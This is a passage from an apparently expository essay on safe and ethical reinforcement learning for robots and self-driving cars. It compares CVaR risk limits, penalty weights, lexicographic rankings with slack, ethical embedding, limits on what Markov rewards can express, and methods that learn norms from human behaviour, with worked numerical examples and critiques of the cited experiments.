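*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) measures both collisions and path lengths for a simulated robot crossing a 12 × 12 metre space among five moving obstacles that do not give way. At every step, a controller that uses calculation rather than learning looks for an action that keeps the CVaR of a distance-based safety measure above a threshold. With the CVaR fixed to cover the worst 1% of outcomes, the robot never collided, but it reached the goal in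 only 1 of 120 runs, because in the rest it got to a point where no action met the limit. With the CVaR covering the worst 99%, which is almost the plain average, the robot collided in 10.8% of runs, and its successful paths averaged 11.6 metres.

The paper's own method uses the strictest level that leaves the robot at least one action, and widens the safety zone around an obstacle that is getting closer. Collisions fell to 5.8% of runs, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 91.7%, and the average successful path grew by about 13%, to 13.0 metres. The wider zone seems to account for most of the fall in collisions and the extra distance. When the researchers kept the zone but fixed the share at 99%, the robot collided in 5.2% of runs and its paths averaged 13.3 metres. Adapting the risk level mainly kept the robot from getting stuck.

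For learned policies, the evidence that limiting CVaR works better than limiting average cost is mixed. He and colleagues trained a simulated robot with a cost of 1 for every step within half a metre of an obstacle, and limited the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. The robot collided in 1.7% of test runs, compared with 4% and 36% for two methods that limit the average over all runs. But two other CVaR methods collided in 12% and 24%, so the choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the limit. In a cleaner comparison, they kept their own method and changed only the share of runs the limit covered. The collision rate was 12% when the limit covered the worst 90% of runs, 10% for the worst half and 1.7% for the worst 10%. A physical robot, in a laboratory laid out like the simulation, collided in 8% of runs.

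*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined a learned policy with a CVaR limit on each step and reduced collisions in a simulated crowd from 41.8% to 2.6%. It is unclear how much time this added. In the main comparison, successful runs averaged 6.9 seconds, against 6.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but a later test of the same policy gives 14.4 seconds.

A limit on each step is also much weaker than a limit on the whole trip. A 1% risk at every step adds up to about 11% over the 12 steps of the long route. *DiffCVaR* permits so much risk that its formal guarantee is about an 80% chance of safety per step of a tenth of a second. Over a run of 7 seconds, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is less than one in a million, so the guarantee does not explain the low collision rate in the experiments.

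### A driving agent with a limit on ethical cost

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, set a limit on the risk that a car imposes on everyone around it. Their agent, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a lateral position on the road and a time of up to two seconds to reach them. Ordinary control software then plans a smooth path and follows it.

For every planned path, the system calculates a risk for each road user at each moment, as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. It predicts where the others will be and checks whether their outlines would overlap with the car's. If they would, it converts the distance between them into a probability, allowing for the uncertainty of the prediction. The harm is a number between 0 and 1,

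H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_a))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants, c_a depends on the angle of the collision, and Δv is the effective collision speed for that road user. Δv is larger for the lighter party. With the paper's constants and speeds in metres per second, a 1,500 kg car that hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 20 metres per second does a harm of about 0.30 to the pedestrian and 0.02 to the car. If the chance of that collision is 10%, the risks are 0.03 and 0.002. The system takes the highest risk along the path for each road user.

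Li and Okhrin trained the agent in two modes. In the ethical mode, the cost combines the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst possible harm. In the selfish mode, it counts only the risk to the agent's own car. The reward covers speed, progress and smoothness, and also gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The limit on risk is therefore added to a reward that already penalises collisions.

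Dangerous moments are rare, so the cost is close to zero at most steps. The agent learns by replaying stored steps, and a random sample of them would contain few dangerous ones. Li and Okhrin made the agent replay a step more often if it had predicted that step's reward or cost badly, and gave more weight to the larger of the two errors.

The agents trained in simulation on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded in six American cities, and were tested on 75 others. The researchers tried cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. For comparison, they trained one agent without the special replay, another that received the same cost as a penalty in its reward, and a third with no ethical cost at all. The August 2025 version of the paper gives these average risks to other road users:

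| Agent | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical mode | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, selfish mode | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Limit without special replay, ethical mode | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Penalty in the reward, ethical mode (no limit) | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| No ethical cost (no limit) | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

In the ethical mode, each tighter limit reduced the risk to others. Li and Okhrin report the same pattern for the selfish mode, but their figures show a higher risk at a limit of 0.75 than at 1.0. They also conclude that protecting others protects the car itself. The ethical agent's own risk was lower than the selfish agent's at limits of 0.6 (0.029 against 0.041) and 0.75 (0.031 against 0.044), but higher at 1.0 (0.031 against 0.025).

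In one scenario, on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, the agent with no ethical cost tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind. In another, a car turned onto the main road in front of the agent, although the agent had the right of way. The agent with no ethical cost and the one without the special replay both hit the car, and EthicAR let it in. The paper gives no journey times, so we don't know how much time EthicAR's caution added.

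### Whether the limit made the difference

The limit alone may not explain why the risk was 0.071, compared with 0.158 under the penalty. The agent with the same limit of 0.6 but without the special replay did no better than the penalty, with a risk of 0.165. The risk improved only when Li and Okhrin combined the limit with more practice on dangerous moments.

The theory gives no reason to expect a limit by itself to outperform a penalty. Once the multiplier has settled, the agent is maximising its reward minus that multiplier times the cost, just as it would with a fixed penalty of that size. Setting a limit can help because training then finds a suitable multiplier, which a designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error. Li and Okhrin tried three limits but report only one version of the penalty, so a larger penalty might have performed as well.

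The results also vary widely, with a spread of 0.074 around 0.071 and 0.135 around 0.158, so the agent with the limit did worse than the agent with the penalty in some cases. If these spreads describe variation between the 75 scenarios, the difference between the averages is still too large for the choice of scenarios to explain. Li and Okhrin trained each agent several times with different random seeds, but their figures do not separate variation between training runs from variation between scenarios.

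Simulation makes the task easier in ways that matter for safety. The agent receives the exact positions and speeds of the nearest road users. During training, the system calculates the cost from the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some noise added, whereas a car on the road would have to predict those paths. The tests also score the agents with the same risk formula used in the training cost, so the agent with no ethical cost was bound to look worse on it. EthicAR had far fewer critical moments than that agent, but this count depends on the same formula, because a moment is critical only if a collision is less than two seconds away and the risk to others is above 0.25.

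In November 2025, Li and Okhrin published a revised version, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. It reports 25–45% fewer conflicts at matched task success, with comfort measures within 5%, across two benchmarks and five training runs with different random seeds. The agent still drives only in simulation.

The limit of 0.6 is also harder to defend than a 1% limit on the chance of losing a robot. It applies to a discounted sum of average risk, inequality and worst possible harm, each multiplied by a weight of 3.33, and few people could say whether 0.6 on that scale is tolerable. A designer who chose limits because people understand them would do better to limit something concrete, such as the number of collisions per thousand trips.

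## Ranking safety above distance, and whether one number can express the ranking

A risk limit lets the robot take as much risk as the limit allows. Under the 1% limit, the robot takes the short route one trip in nine, even though a route with half the permitted risk is always available. A penalty L also lets the robot trade safety for distance. With L at 200, the robot accepts an extra percentage point of risk whenever that saves more than two steps. If L represents a bystander's injury, a large enough saving in steps will outweigh the injury.

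Some designers think that certain harms should never be traded for a shorter route, and would rank safety above distance. *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, gives the example of a robot that goes to buy something and should never steal it. However large the penalty for theft, stealing would still give a higher reward if it saved enough. With a ranking, the designer also doesn't have to decide how many steps a person's safety is worth.

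### Lexicographic ordering and slack

A lexicographic ordering compares options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If safety ranks above distance, distance counts only between routes with exactly the same risk.

To see how much this can demand, give the robot a third route, a detour of 500 steps with a 0.4% chance of loss:

| Route | Steps | Chance of loss | Expected cost, L = 200 | Expected cost, L = 500,000 |
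|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 5% | 16 | 25,006 |
| Long | 12 | 0.5% | 13 | 2,512 |
| Detour | 500 | 0.4% | 500.8 | 2,500 |

Under a strict ranking, the agent takes the detour because the risk is 0.4% rather than 0.5%, regardless of the 488 extra steps. Over 1,000 trips, the detour saves one robot on average and adds 488,000 steps. A designer using a penalty instead would have to set L above 488,000 to get the same choice.

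Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, consider such an ordering too rigid when a minimal risk would bring a large saving. They add slack, the amount of a higher aim that the agent may give up to improve a lower one. With a slack of 0.2 percentage points, the robot may take any route with a risk of at most 0.6%. The long route and the detour both qualify, and the robot takes the long route because it is shorter, at 12 steps.

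Wray and colleagues also let the order of the aims depend on the situation. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads but not on others. If the driver is tired, the planner prefers the roads where the car can drive itself, with no slack. If the driver is alert, it prefers the fastest route, perhaps with some slack to include more of those roads. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein (2015) extended the method to problems in which the planner cannot observe the full state, and tested it on road data from ten major cities.

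### How slack differs from a fixed limit

Slack works like a limit measured from the safest available option. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein solve the problem in that form in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*. For the robot, the planner would first minimise risk, which gives 0.4%, and then minimise distance with the risk limited to 0.4% plus the slack. One advantage they give is that some policy always satisfies the slack, whereas a fixed limit may be too tight for any policy to meet. But slack doesn't cap the total risk, so the robot would still set out if the safest route had a 20% chance of loss.

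Slack also makes the robot's choice depend on routes it will never take. If a fourth route opens with 10,000 steps and a 0.25% risk, the slack now allows a risk of at most 0.45%. This rules out the 12-step long route, so the robot switches to the 500-step detour. A fixed penalty or a fixed limit would not produce this switch.

The 12-step answer assumes that the robot is not allowed to choose at random. Miura and colleagues point out that a random policy can use slack that would otherwise be left over. The robot could take the short route on one trip in 45, which would raise its risk to exactly 0.6% and cut the average trip to about 11.9 steps. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, warn that random choice can be ethically questionable, or impossible, where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment.

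The original algorithm by Wray and colleagues doesn't handle the slack in this way. It shares the slack out among individual decisions. If δ is the total slack, the algorithm removes, in every state, each action that is worse than the best one by more than

η = (1 − γ)δ

Discounted losses of η at every step add up to at most η / (1 − γ), which equals the total slack δ, so the agent can't exceed it. With γ at 0.99, a total slack of 0.2 percentage points allows a loss of only 0.002 points per decision. If the danger on every route comes early, discounting hardly reduces it, and the robot gives up 0.1 points in the single decision to take the long route. The algorithm removes that route and sends the robot on the detour, even though a loss of 0.1 points is within the total slack. Wray and colleagues say that a designer can relax the per-decision bound in practice. Miura and colleagues note that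 dividing the slack among decisions can produce policies that are arbitrarily worse than the best one.

### Calculating a weight that gives the same answer as a ranking

Ethical embedding, the method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, calculates a weight on the ethical term large enough that the best policy is also the most ethical one. The designer can then train the agent on one number and still get the policy that is best under the ranking.

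The designer starts with one reward for progress on the task and a separate ethical reward, which combines penalties for breaking norms with bonuses for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if its total penalty is as small as possible and its total bonus is as large as possible. The designer wants the ethical policy with the highest task return.

Every policy then has a task return and an ethical return, which can be plotted as a point on a chart. The algorithm calculates the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of weights for the two returns. It only needs the policies on the hull that are best for some pair of positive weights.

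From the hull, the algorithm picks the policy with the highest ethical return and the one that comes next. Let their task returns be T₁ and T₂, and their ethical returns E₁ and E₂. The ethical policy is best once T₁ + wE₁ exceeds T₂ + wE₂, so the weight w has to exceed

(T₂ − T₁) / (E₁ − E₂)

The algorithm only needs to compare the ethical policy with the runner-up on the hull, because the runner-up is the last policy that the ethical policy overtakes as the weight rises.

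Let the robot's ethical term be −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The detour has a distance return of −500 and an ethical return of −0.004, and the long route has −12 and −0.005. For the robot to prefer the detour, the weight on the ethical term must exceed 488 / 0.001, or 488,000. Before the detour was added, a weight of 133 was enough, so one slightly safer route multiplies the necessary weight by more than 3,600. If the detour's risk were 0.49% instead of 0.4%, the weight would have to exceed 4.88 million.

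### The garbage experiment

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested their method on a small grid where two agents walk to their destinations and garbage blocks the way of the one that is learning. It earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 for every other step. The ethical reward is 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and −10 for throwing it at the other walker. Three policies are on the hull:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when the weight is |
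|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage away regardless of the other walker | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hits the other walker | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

They set the weight at 0.71 and trained an agent with Q-learning. It settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 runs.

The necessary ethical weight depends on the scale of the ethical rewards, so a weight of 0.7 does not mean that ethics counts for less than the task. In the journal version, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022), the ethical rewards are 1 and −1, and the necessary weight is 7. The article's passage on learning still gives the weight as 0.71, apparently left over from the earlier version. With rewards of 1 and −1, a weight of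 0.71 would make the unethical policy the best one by a wide margin. A designer who reuses a weight without checking the scale of the rewards could make the same mistake in a real machine.

A weight just above the minimum also leaves little room for error. At 0.71, the ethical policy has a combined return of 2.294 and the regimented policy 2.282, so an agent whose estimates are off by 1% could easily prefer the regimented one. At a weight of 2, the gap between them would be 1.56. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight because they want to interfere as little as possible with the agent's original task, but a larger weight would be safer.

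### The conditions of the guarantee

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent can behave ethically. There are then only finitely many fixed policies, so the weights needed to rule out each unethical one have a maximum, and any weight above that maximum rules out all of them.

The proof does not hold when the choice is continuous. Suppose a robot can pass a hazard at any distance m up to 1 metre, each metre adds one step, and the risk is 0.01(1 − m)². The safest distance is 1 metre, but the distance that minimises steps plus L times the risk is 50/L metres less. The robot therefore passes 5 centimetres too close when L is 1,000, and half a millimetre too close when L is 100,000. No finite penalty gives exactly the safest path, although half a millimetre will rarely matter.

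The condition that ethical behaviour must be possible is strict in the journal version, where an ethical policy never breaks a norm. If losing the robot counts as breaking a norm, none of its routes qualifies, because all of them carry some risk. The earlier definition requires only the best achievable ethical return, which the detour provides.

The designer also has to know how likely each outcome of each action is, because the algorithm needs these probabilities to calculate the hull. But calculating the hull already finds the ethical policy, which leaves the agent little to learn. The method seems most useful for finding a weight in a simplified model before training an agent in a more realistic one, where the guarantee no longer applies.

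Calculating the hull is also slow when there are many values. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the method to a full ranking of moral values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. They proved that for any lexicographic ordering in a finite problem, some set of positive weights makes the top-ranked policy the best one. In grids with one dimension per value and seven cells along each dimension, the algorithm took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of values, 13 took more than ten hours.

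### What a weight of 488,000 does to learning

The weights in the garbage experiment were small because one policy avoided the harm entirely with only a modest drop in performance. The robot's weight is far larger because the detour lowers the chance of a loss by only 0.1 percentage points and adds 488 steps. Neither experiment by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tests a weight close to this large.

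The smallest sufficient weight is again a poor choice, because an agent would need too many runs to learn which route is better. With L at 500,000, just above the minimum, the detour is better than the long route by 12 on average, but a single loss subtracts 500,000 from the return, so the returns of individual runs vary by tens of thousands. An agent that compares average returns would need about 62 million runs on each route before the difference of 12 reached twice its standard error. With L at 1 million, the difference is 512, and about 137,000 runs on each route are enough.

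Raising the weight further helps only up to a point. However large L is, the agent still has to learn which route is safer when the risks are 0.4% and 0.5%, which takes about 36,000 runs on each route by the same standard. About 320 robots would be lost in those runs, so the agent has to learn this in simulation. A strict ranking has the same problem, because an agent that ranks routes by risk has to estimate the same two probabilities.

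The algorithm's learning rate also matters. In the garbage experiment, each update moved an estimate 80% of the way towards the latest result, which works when outcomes are nearly predictable. If the robot treated each route as a single choice and learned at that rate, one loss on the detour would lower the detour's estimated value by about 400,000. The robot would then avoid the detour until several exploratory trips without a loss had raised the estimate again.

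A large penalty also makes it hard to learn about distance. If the designer rescales the rewards so that the penalty for a loss is 1, the penalty for each step is two millionths, and the agent can hardly detect which of two equally safe routes is shorter. Keeping separate estimates of risk and distance solves this, because the rare losses no longer obscure the number of steps. But two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so a strict ranking of estimates would ignore length and pick the route with the lower estimated risk, even if the difference were due to chance. An agent that ranks safety first therefore needs some slack, if only to allow for measurement error.

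### What a single reward cannot express

Several theorems show that a single reward cannot express certain priorities, which seems to contradict the embedding guarantee. They are about Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action and ignore what happened earlier. (Such a reward cannot express a duty that arises from an earlier violation unless the state records the violation.)

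Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of the paths an agent might follow. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, the agent must take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. A robot that must take a risky shortcut at exactly one of two junctions has a task of this kind. If both acceptable policies earn the highest return, the shortcut and the safe road are equally good at each junction, so a robot that takes both shortcuts also earns the highest return. The designer can prevent this by recording the robot's first choice in the state.

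Another of their examples is weaker because the acceptable policy differs from a forbidden one only in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) compares policies by their outcomes, so by that standard these two are equally good.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They applied it to a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The acceptable policies were cautious enough never to risk slipping into the fire. Q-learning quickly learned one of them from the reward the algorithm found. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned a policy that came close to the acceptable ones but did not match them. A single numerical reward can therefore make an agent cautious if the designer chooses it well for that grid.

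But they also prove that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward. The weight in the robot's reward has a similar weakness, since 133 was enough only until the detour opened.

### The best policy and the order of all the others

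In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if a single Markov reward puts all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several rewards, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. They deal directly with lexicographic orderings, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce except in trivial cases, such as two rewards that always agree. If distance has no weight, the sum is indifferent between a short and a long route with the same risk, and if it has any weight, a large enough reduction in distance outweighs a small enough increase in risk.

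The robot can produce such small differences by mixing its routes. Suppose it takes the short route on one trip in 47 and the detour on the rest. Its risk is about 0.498%, just below the 0.5% of the long route, and its average trip is 489 steps. A strict ranking puts this mixture above the long route. A weight of 500,000 puts it below, and only a weight above 22 million reverses that. As the share of short trips approaches one in 46, the risk approaches 0.5% and the weight needed to reverse the order grows without limit. So no finite weight puts every pair of policies in the right order.

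The embedding guarantee still holds because it covers only the best policy. With a weight of 500,000, the detour is still the best policy, as the ranking requires. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can make any policy the best one if the policy takes a fixed action in each state. For example, the designer could give a reward of 1 for every action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate ask for the right order among all policies because training in a complex world seldom finds the best one. If training ends with an inferior policy, the reward should at least have favoured the less harmful of the inferior ones.

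A wrong order hardly matters in the robot's case. Few people would want an average of 489 steps instead of 12 to reduce the risk by 0.002 percentage points, so the weight arguably gives the better answer. The car experiment by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is more worrying. A simulated car should rank avoiding pedestrians first, a comfortable ride second and reaching its destination third. The top-ranked policy harms nobody, hits no bumps and has a task return of 6, compared with 10 for the policy that considers only the task. The algorithm found that weights of 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, the reverse of the intended ranking, were enough to make this policy the best.

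Each pedestrian hit and each bump carries a penalty of 10 before weighting. These weights reduce the penalty to 5.5 for a pedestrian and 7.5 for a bump, so an agent that had not yet learned to avoid both would choose to hit a pedestrian over a bump. The paper is inconsistent about which weight belongs to comfort and which to safety, but even if they are swapped, two bumps are penalized more than one pedestrian. Choosing the smallest weights has produced the right best policy but ranked the policies below it terribly. A designer could avoid the worst of this by requiring safety to have a much larger weight than comfort.

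### Limits, slack and other preferences beyond a single reward

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for limits. No Markov reward ranks policies in the same order as the rule "meet the limit first, then maximise the return", except where the limit makes no difference or the two rewards agree. The final value of a Lagrange multiplier, used as a penalty weight, can therefore lead to a good policy without expressing the whole preference.

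If the ordering allows slack, the best policy may be one that no set of weights selects. Deschamps and colleagues describe such policies, which no other policy beats on every aim. A 300-step route with a 0.45% risk would be one. At weights below 488,000 the long route has a lower weighted total, and at weights above that the detour does. If the designer allows a slack of 0.05 percentage points and forbids random choice, the robot should take the 300-step route, but no weight will make it do so. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved that some set of weights always selects the top-ranked policy under a strict ordering.

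Skalse and Abate also consider risk aversion. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists represent this preference with a curve that gives less value to each further unit of return. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return for all conceivable runs. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward does not take into account.

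Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent must remain able to do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start", which would be a sensible rule for a rover. For any known map, a designer can write a reward that penalises every place with no way back. But those places depend on the terrain, so no single reward does this on every map. They conclude that ordinary rewards fail here, because reinforcement learning is meant to work in places the designer doesn't know in advance.

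### Evidence that would decide between weights and rankings

The theorems cannot show which method produces safer machines. To find out, researchers would have to train one agent with a weight and another with separate estimates and a ranking, on the same maps for the same amount of training, and count each agent's harms and steps at intervals. If the weighted agent did more harm only in the first hours of simulated training, the wrong order among inferior policies would matter little. If its final policies also did more harm, that would be a strong reason to use a ranking. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent can lose when a single reward only approximates several aims.

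The same agents should then move to maps with new routes, with the weight unchanged. If a safer road opens, the old weight may be too small to make the agent choose it, while a ranking would need no new numbers. But the ranking might send the agent on detours that nobody wants, so the researchers would also have to ask the people responsible whether they accept the extra distance.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, found that the policy their algorithm calculates can differ substantially from the alternatives. They model preferences as a nonlinear function of several returns, so the result does not directly concern strict rankings. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a way to infer ranked priorities from the preferences that people or other agents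 express. If a ranking predicted people's choices between routes better than any weighted sum, that would be good evidence that it represents what they want. The most informative choices would be ones like the detour, where a tiny gain in safety adds hundreds of steps.

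## Learning the priorities from what people do and prefer

Penalties, limits and rankings cover only the harms a designer has thought of. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a supermarket shopping robot. Its designer will remember that it must find and pay for goods, but may overlook lost children, wet floors or elderly customers who need help, and would struggle to assign a number to each. Most customers handle these situations without a list. Wu and Lin therefore want the agent to learn its priorities from records of what people do. Other researchers ask people to judge what the machine should do.

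People's behaviour can show where they see danger. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) estimates the risk around a robot from videos of people, treating the places they avoid and the detours they make as signs of danger. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) train an agent on recordings of experts carrying out a task safely. The agent can observe the task reward but has to infer the experts' safety limits from their behaviour.

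People's actions depend on their beliefs as well as their values. Someone who sends the two-route robot the short way may care little about losing it, or may not know about the 5% risk.

### How ethics shaping turns behaviour into reward

The usual way to learn from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recordings of people doing the agent's task. Wu and Lin object that such recordings are expensive, tend to come from only a few people, and may show them doing the task badly. Recordings of people doing other things are much easier to get. If most people behave ethically, as Wu and Lin assume, the agent can learn ethics from those recordings and the task from its ordinary reward.

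Their method, ethics shaping, first estimates a human policy. For each state, it counts how often people took each action and subtracts the average count, which gives every action a score Δ. The probability that people consider an action right is then proportional to

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

where C is the designer's confidence in the human data, set at 0.95 in the experiments. The method then compares this human policy with the agent's current policy. Their distance D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. The extra reward for an action is

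- −c_n × D, if people almost never take the action and the agent is more likely to take it than they are
- +c_p × D, if people nearly always take the action and the agent is less likely to take it than they are
- 0 otherwise

The designer chooses c_n and c_p, and also the thresholds for "almost never" and "nearly always".

Suppose six out of ten people took the safe path at a fork and four took a shortcut. The average count is 5, so the scores are +1 and −1, and the human policy gives the shortcut a probability of about 0.3%, although 40% of the people took it. For an agent that still chooses at random, D is about 2.25. With c_n and c_p set to 1 and a threshold of 1% at either end, the agent loses 2.25 for taking the shortcut and gains 2.25 for taking the safe path. The formula treats each recorded action as a vote on which action is right, and it turns a narrow majority into near certainty.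 This is harmless for a rule nearly everyone follows, but it can also make the agent treat a habit as a duty when only a bare majority of people share it.

Ethics shaping is not potential-based, so it can change which route is best. But the penalty shrinks as the agent's policy approaches the human policy, so a shortcut can become attractive again.

### Three tasks with simulated people

In the first of Wu and Lin's three tasks, a robot crosses a room of 10 × 10 cells to fetch milk. It earns 20 for the milk and loses 1 for every other step. The 48,620 shortest routes all take 18 steps and earn the same reward. The room also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a quiet baby's cell hurts the baby, while entering a crying baby's cell comforts it. On average over 1,000 runs, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more with ethics shaping than without it, and learned the route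 to the milk about as fast. It also comforted more babies than the people in its data, who responded only to babies next to them, whereas the robot planned its route around the extra reward.

The other two tasks put a car on a busy multi-lane road, with a penalty of 20 for a collision and a bonus of 0.5 for driving straight. In one, injured cats lie in some lanes. Over 150 runs, the car with ethics shaping hit far fewer cats than the car without it, with no significant difference in collisions or total reward. In the other, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the car can rescue them by driving to where they are. The car with ethics shaping rescued many more people, with a slightly lower total reward and about as many collisions.

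Wu and Lin generated the "human" data in all of these experiments with random walks that followed rules they had written, such as comforting an adjacent crying baby with a probability of 95%. The results show that the method can recover rules from a record of behaviour, but not that real behaviour contains the right rules, which the whole approach assumes. In the task with the cats, the simulated drivers avoided cats first and other cars second. Wu and Lin say that the cats stand for any victim, including injured people, but a car that learned this priority literally would risk hitting another car to avoid a cat.

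Collecting data from people with many different goals should average out faults that come from pursuing a particular goal, but faults that most people share, such as driving a little too fast, will stay in the data.

### A reputation that scales the reward

Later methods give the agent a separate source of norms. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) adds a second reward from a model trained to classify descriptions of behaviour as normal or not, and tests this in three text-based worlds. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of norms. The designer writes down laws and safety rules that determine which actions are permitted, and if the agent chooses any other action, the system carries out the closest permitted one. Unwritten social norms, which a model learns from data, are preferences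 among the permitted actions. The agent can break these social norms, but loses reputation if it does.

Reputation, w, is a number between 0 and 1. After each action it becomes

w ← min(w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ)

where δ measures how well the action complied with both kinds of norm. It is 1 for full compliance and falls to 0 as the action moves away from what the norms allow. A violation therefore lowers the reputation at once, and good behaviour restores it slowly at first and then faster. With α at 10, an agent with no reputation regains all of it in four steps; with α at 0.1 it needs 45. A positive task reward is multiplied by w and a negative one by 2 − w, so an agent in disgrace earns nothing for success and pays double for each step.

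Varys and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which the quickest route to the goal crosses a lawn. The agent loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal, and the learned norm is to keep off the grass. Two of the three routes break it, one more seriously than the other. Their returns depend on how soon the agent is forgiven:

| Steps to regain full reputation | Quickest route, over the lawn | Middle route, partly over the lawn | Route around the lawn |
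|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

The designer can keep lowering α until the route around the lawn is the best one, and lowering it further does no harm, because an agent that breaks no norm never loses reputation. Varys and colleagues present this as a way to avoid designing an ethical reward by hand, but α has much the same role as the penalty L, and the resulting penalty varies oddly with timing. The agent loses whatever reward it would have earned while its reputation recovered, so it loses little if it crosses the lawn early in a long journey and nearly everything if it crosses just before the goal, even though the damage to the grass is the same. Making reputation part of the state does have an advantage, since the reward can then depend on past violations.

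In the main experiment, the agent's car has to cross a simulated road junction from west to east, and a car going from north to south has priority. The agent chooses a speed about ten times a second, and the task reward encourages it to cross as fast as possible. The written rules are a speed limit of 50 km/h and a standard driving model that prevents crashes. The learned norms are the range of speeds at which other drivers accelerate and brake, with a tolerance of 1 km/h.

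With the written rules alone, the agent crossed in about 150 steps, accelerating hard to avoid stopping. With the learned norms alone, it took about 160 steps, accelerated like the other drivers, broke the speed limit as some of them did, and drove through the junction without giving way. With both, and when it needed 45 steps to regain its reputation, it waited its turn and took 225 steps. The drivers in the data took between 217 and 225. When the agent could regain its reputation in 15 steps or fewer, it finished in about 200.

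The result for the learned norms alone is the most useful, because it shows how imitation can fail. An agent that treats every norm as equally breakable will break the one that delays it most, which at a junction is the duty to give way. The match with human drivers is weaker evidence, because Varys and colleagues simulated those drivers with the same driving model that supplied the safety rules. The two sources of norms were therefore bound to agree on most things. They also tried several values of α and kept the one that matched. It is debatable, too, whether gentle acceleration is worth a delay of 75 steps, or about seven seconds, when the faster car broke no law or safety rule.

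### Driving style and the preferences of passengers

People may also not want a machine to behave as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues recorded 15 students driving in a simulator for *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). The students later rode as passengers in simulated cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's, and their own. They were not told which style was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and mistakenly believed that the style they preferred was theirs. An agent that copied their driving would have taken more risks than they wanted. The sample is small and young, but the finding is a good reason to ask people for their judgement instead of recording what they do.

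### The Ethical Decision Head

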